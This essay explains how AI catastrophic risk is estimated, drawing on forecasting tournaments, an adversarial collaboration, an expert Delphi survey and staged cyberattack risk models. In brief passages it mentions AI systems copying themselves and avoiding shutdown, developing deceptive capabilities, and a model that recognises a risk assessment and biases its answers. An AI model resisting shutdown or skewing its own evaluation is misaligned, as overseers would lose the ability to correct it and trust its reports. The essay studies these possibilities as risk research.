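AI researchers know most about the first. Intelligence analysts may know more about the second, and people who run hospitals, power grids and regulators about the third. If two people agree on the first two but one expects defences to fail 50% of the time and the other 5%, their overall risk estimates will differ tenfold.

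### Are accurate forecasters more worried or less?

In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers was correlated with their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

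In this tournament, the best short-run forecasters did not give lower estimates of the risk than the worst ones did. This removes the support for the popular argument that the risk must be low because the best forecasters think it is.

The result doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging long-term risk. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on accuracy scores and can hide a real relationship. If skill and risk estimates had a true correlation of 0.3, but skill explained only a fifth of the variation in scores, the expected correlation between scores and risk estimates would be 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. Even with answers from all 169 participants, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. And many of the questions were about climate technology or weapons, so someone especially good at forecasting AI might not have stood out.

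More of the forecasting questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The results may show which group forecasts AI better over eight years, but a follow-up study suggests that they will not settle the argument about 2100.

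### Why do experts and superforecasters disagree?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The organisers chose both groups because they disagreed strongly, so neither group's median represents AI experts or superforecasters in general.

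| Median answer | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

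The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap between their estimates. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming does not explain it either, since both groups expected it this century.

They disagreed about what would happen next: how long AI would take to move far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Different starting points lay behind these disagreements. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Worried participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The worried participants also gave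 more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Neither a career in machine learning nor a good forecasting record qualifies someone to judge which starting point is right.

The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They could expect the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Another informative question was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk, which suggests that many estimates are far from independent.

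The worried group's median fell, but not mainly because the sceptics had persuaded them. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited policymakers' and the public's attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4, so they had changed their view of institutions rather than of AI. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't always change scholars' minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

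The two groups' final estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, but a decision may not depend on which group is right. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one argued that policies should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

### What did 272 experts expect by 2030?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a larger panel about 24 kinds of AI risk over a shorter period. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and then revise their answers after seeing everyone else's.

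To qualify for the survey, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, policy group or university, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Participants did not have to show that they could forecast. The team invited people from its own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let others nominate themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people invited through the two routes the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

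The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three. They rated only risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming nobody would take new measures against AI risks and once assuming governments and organisations would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

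The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks the panel considered most severe:

| Risk | No new measures (95% interval) | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
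| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With them, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance, and five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality and unemployment.

These figures are much less comparable with the tournament's than they look. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, so an event could meet this definition without coming close to threatening humanity.

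The table also gives averages, while the tournament reported medians. If 80 of 100 experts give a risk a 2% chance and the other 20 give it 50%, the average is 11.6% but the median is 2%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the gap between the average and the median could be large.

A reader also cannot add up the risks to find the chance of at least one catastrophe. If eighteen risks of 10% each were independent, that chance would be 85%, but if all eighteen always happened together, it would be 10%. The panel did not estimate the combined chance, and Saeri and colleagues warned that the outcomes are probably correlated.

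### Which results might a different panel change?

Of the 227 experts whose type of employer appears in the results, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 (4%) at frontier AI companies. If those 9 had all given a risk a 40% chance and everyone else had given it 20%, the average would have been 20.8%. If frontier staff had made up half the panel, it would have been 30%. They might instead have given lower estimates than the other experts, because they know of safeguards that outsiders have not seen or because they have a financial interest in appearing safe.

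Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that including more superforecasters would probably have lowered their estimated probabilities of catastrophe. They report that their figures are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, but that is a loose check, because it would still hold if the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks should have been 3%.

The ranking of the risks may also depend on who rated each one. Only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities, and people tend to specialise in problems they consider serious. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth when the experts who claimed to know about it rated its severity, but eighth when all 272 experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list.

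The panel also gave most of the responsibility for dealing with these risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Only 21 of the 227 experts worked for a frontier company or a government. A panel with more developers might have assigned more of the responsibility to the businesses and people who use AI. One panelist did so, comparing developers to the makers of knives. Saeri and colleagues consider this mostly a disagreement about values, so better evidence about AI would not resolve it.

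The experts also expected pragmatic measures to reduce all 24 risks, and they considered users and the public more exposed than the companies that supply computing power. These two results look more reliable, because another qualified panel seems unlikely to reverse either.

The study set a demanding standard for consensus on such ratings. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and most had to match it exactly. The main text defines "most" as more than 60%, but the supplement defines it as more than 50%.

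### How a staged risk model works

Another approach is to avoid asking anyone for the whole probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split a harm into parts that specialists can estimate separately. They developed the method on AI-enabled cyberattacks, and it has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining lists of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 possibilities, so the team kept a smaller set that was plausible and representative.
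2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage a success would do.
3. Estimate each of these without AI, using past incidents and expert reviewers.
4. Find a benchmark that is relevant to each one.
5. Ask specialists how each would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, for about five levels of difficulty. The team uses the IDEA protocol, so the specialists make private estimates before and after a discussion.
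6. Combine the estimates. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each part from that expert's ranges, calculates the result, and repeats this many times.

The expected annual harm in a scenario is then:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To check the third step, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer and three errors.

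The sixth step shows how quickly uncertainty grows. Suppose a hypothetical harm happens only if three stages all succeed, and specialists are 90% sure of the following ranges. The ranges for the second and third stages assume the earlier stages have succeeded.

| Stage | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Second | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Third | 10% | 20% | 40% |
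| All three (multiplied) | 0.05% | 0.4% | 3.2% |

Each specialist might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but the product of their estimates might be wrong by a factor of eight. If the specialists' errors are independent, some will cancel, and the 90% range for the product is about 0.12% to 1.3%. If all the specialists make the same mistake, such as underestimating AI, the range is the full 0.05% to 3.2%.

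Shared errors also raise the average, even though no specialist has changed a best guess, because an error upwards adds more to the product than an equal error downwards takes away. If each range follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities that multiply, the average of the product is about 0.52% with independent errors and 0.89% with shared ones.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out some links of this kind. For example, more people might attempt an attack if AI made success more likely, but the model treats the number of attackers and the chance of success separately. The ranges also describe uncertainty about typical values, so the model probably underestimates risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those events separately, which means the method is least suited to the worst catastrophes.

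### Objections from people who build risk models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects further objections from a workshop of 22 experts. Several of its authors, including Murray, build such models, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

It is hard to find people to make the estimates because few know both AI and the hazard well. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from such people for a single risk model. Superforecasters could fill some of the gaps. In the laboratory trial with novices, superforecasters predicted the novices' success rate without AI much better than virologists did. But Jackson and colleagues considered it an open question whether superforecasters could judge how much an AI capability helps with one technical stage of a cyberattack. Murray and colleagues have specialists make the estimates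 and superforecasters question their reasons.

Adding stages can make each one easier to estimate, but it also adds relationships between them. Five quantities have 10 possible pairwise correlations, and ten quantities have 45. Most models ignore these correlations, although an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. Workshop participants worried that a very detailed model would look more accurate than its data allowed.

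Each model also covers only some of the ways a harm could happen, so its estimate of the total risk may be a lower bound. This matters more to someone deciding whether a system is safe enough to release than to someone deciding which defence to improve first. Most models assume that defenders won't adapt, but in practice both attackers and defenders do.

The most basic objection is that nobody can check the estimates against past catastrophes, as an insurer can check a flood model against records of floods. Researchers can at least check some parts of the estimates, for example by measuring in a controlled trial how much an AI model helps novice hackers and comparing the result with specialists' earlier estimates.

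### Can language models stand in for the experts?

Murray and colleagues also simulated experts by telling a language model to answer as each of five invented cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, then averaging the answers. This costs far less than a month of real specialists' time, which makes it practical to repeat the estimates whenever a new AI model comes out.

In tests, the simulated experts' estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks and changed sensibly when the attacker or the defences became stronger. They closely followed the trends and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. When given two benchmarks of similar abilities, the simulated experts produced estimates within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

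These tests mostly measure consistency. A language model that always overestimated AI's effect by ten points would easily pass the last one, and matching one human group is weak evidence when the other group answered differently. One model playing five roles is also unlikely to give five independent opinions. In the study described earlier, nine separate AI judges were worth about two independent ones, and five roles played by a single model probably have even more errors in common.

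Jackson and colleagues also raised the problem of circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they are meant to measure. A more capable model might recognise that it was taking part in a risk assessment and bias its answers. Because human experts are scarce, they did not want to rule out simulated ones, but they called for rigorous validation and human oversight. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before trials of how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. Comparing the predictions with the results would test accuracy as well as consistency.

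### Should anyone publish the numbers?

Murray and colleagues argue for numerical risk estimates because, unlike vague warnings, they can turn out wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the damage stays flat, its makers have to look for the mistake. Numbers also show where experts disagree and allow comparisons with other industries. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours.

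Readers can also give a published number more authority than the researchers claimed for it. Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarize expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that their 10% level is a reference point, not an objective threshold. But they also write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and a legislator could easily quote that statement without the caveats. Published figures may also make later estimates less independent, since participants in the adversarial collaboration expected to learn a lot from changes in their peers' views.

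Security is a reason to withhold some details. Participants at the workshop favoured sharing general findings widely while restricting detailed scenarios and sensitive values to trusted technical bodies. Outsiders could not then rerun the calculation, but they could still examine its structure and ask which stages it left out. They could also learn whether separate models rank possible defences in the same order. The rankings can match even when the damage estimates differ widely, and knowing whether they match may be more useful than knowing the estimated damage.

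A panel's percentages for broad categories of risk need no such restrictions. Saeri and colleagues published their data, so readers can look at the spread of answers to see whether the 21.5% reflects widespread alarm or a few very high ones.
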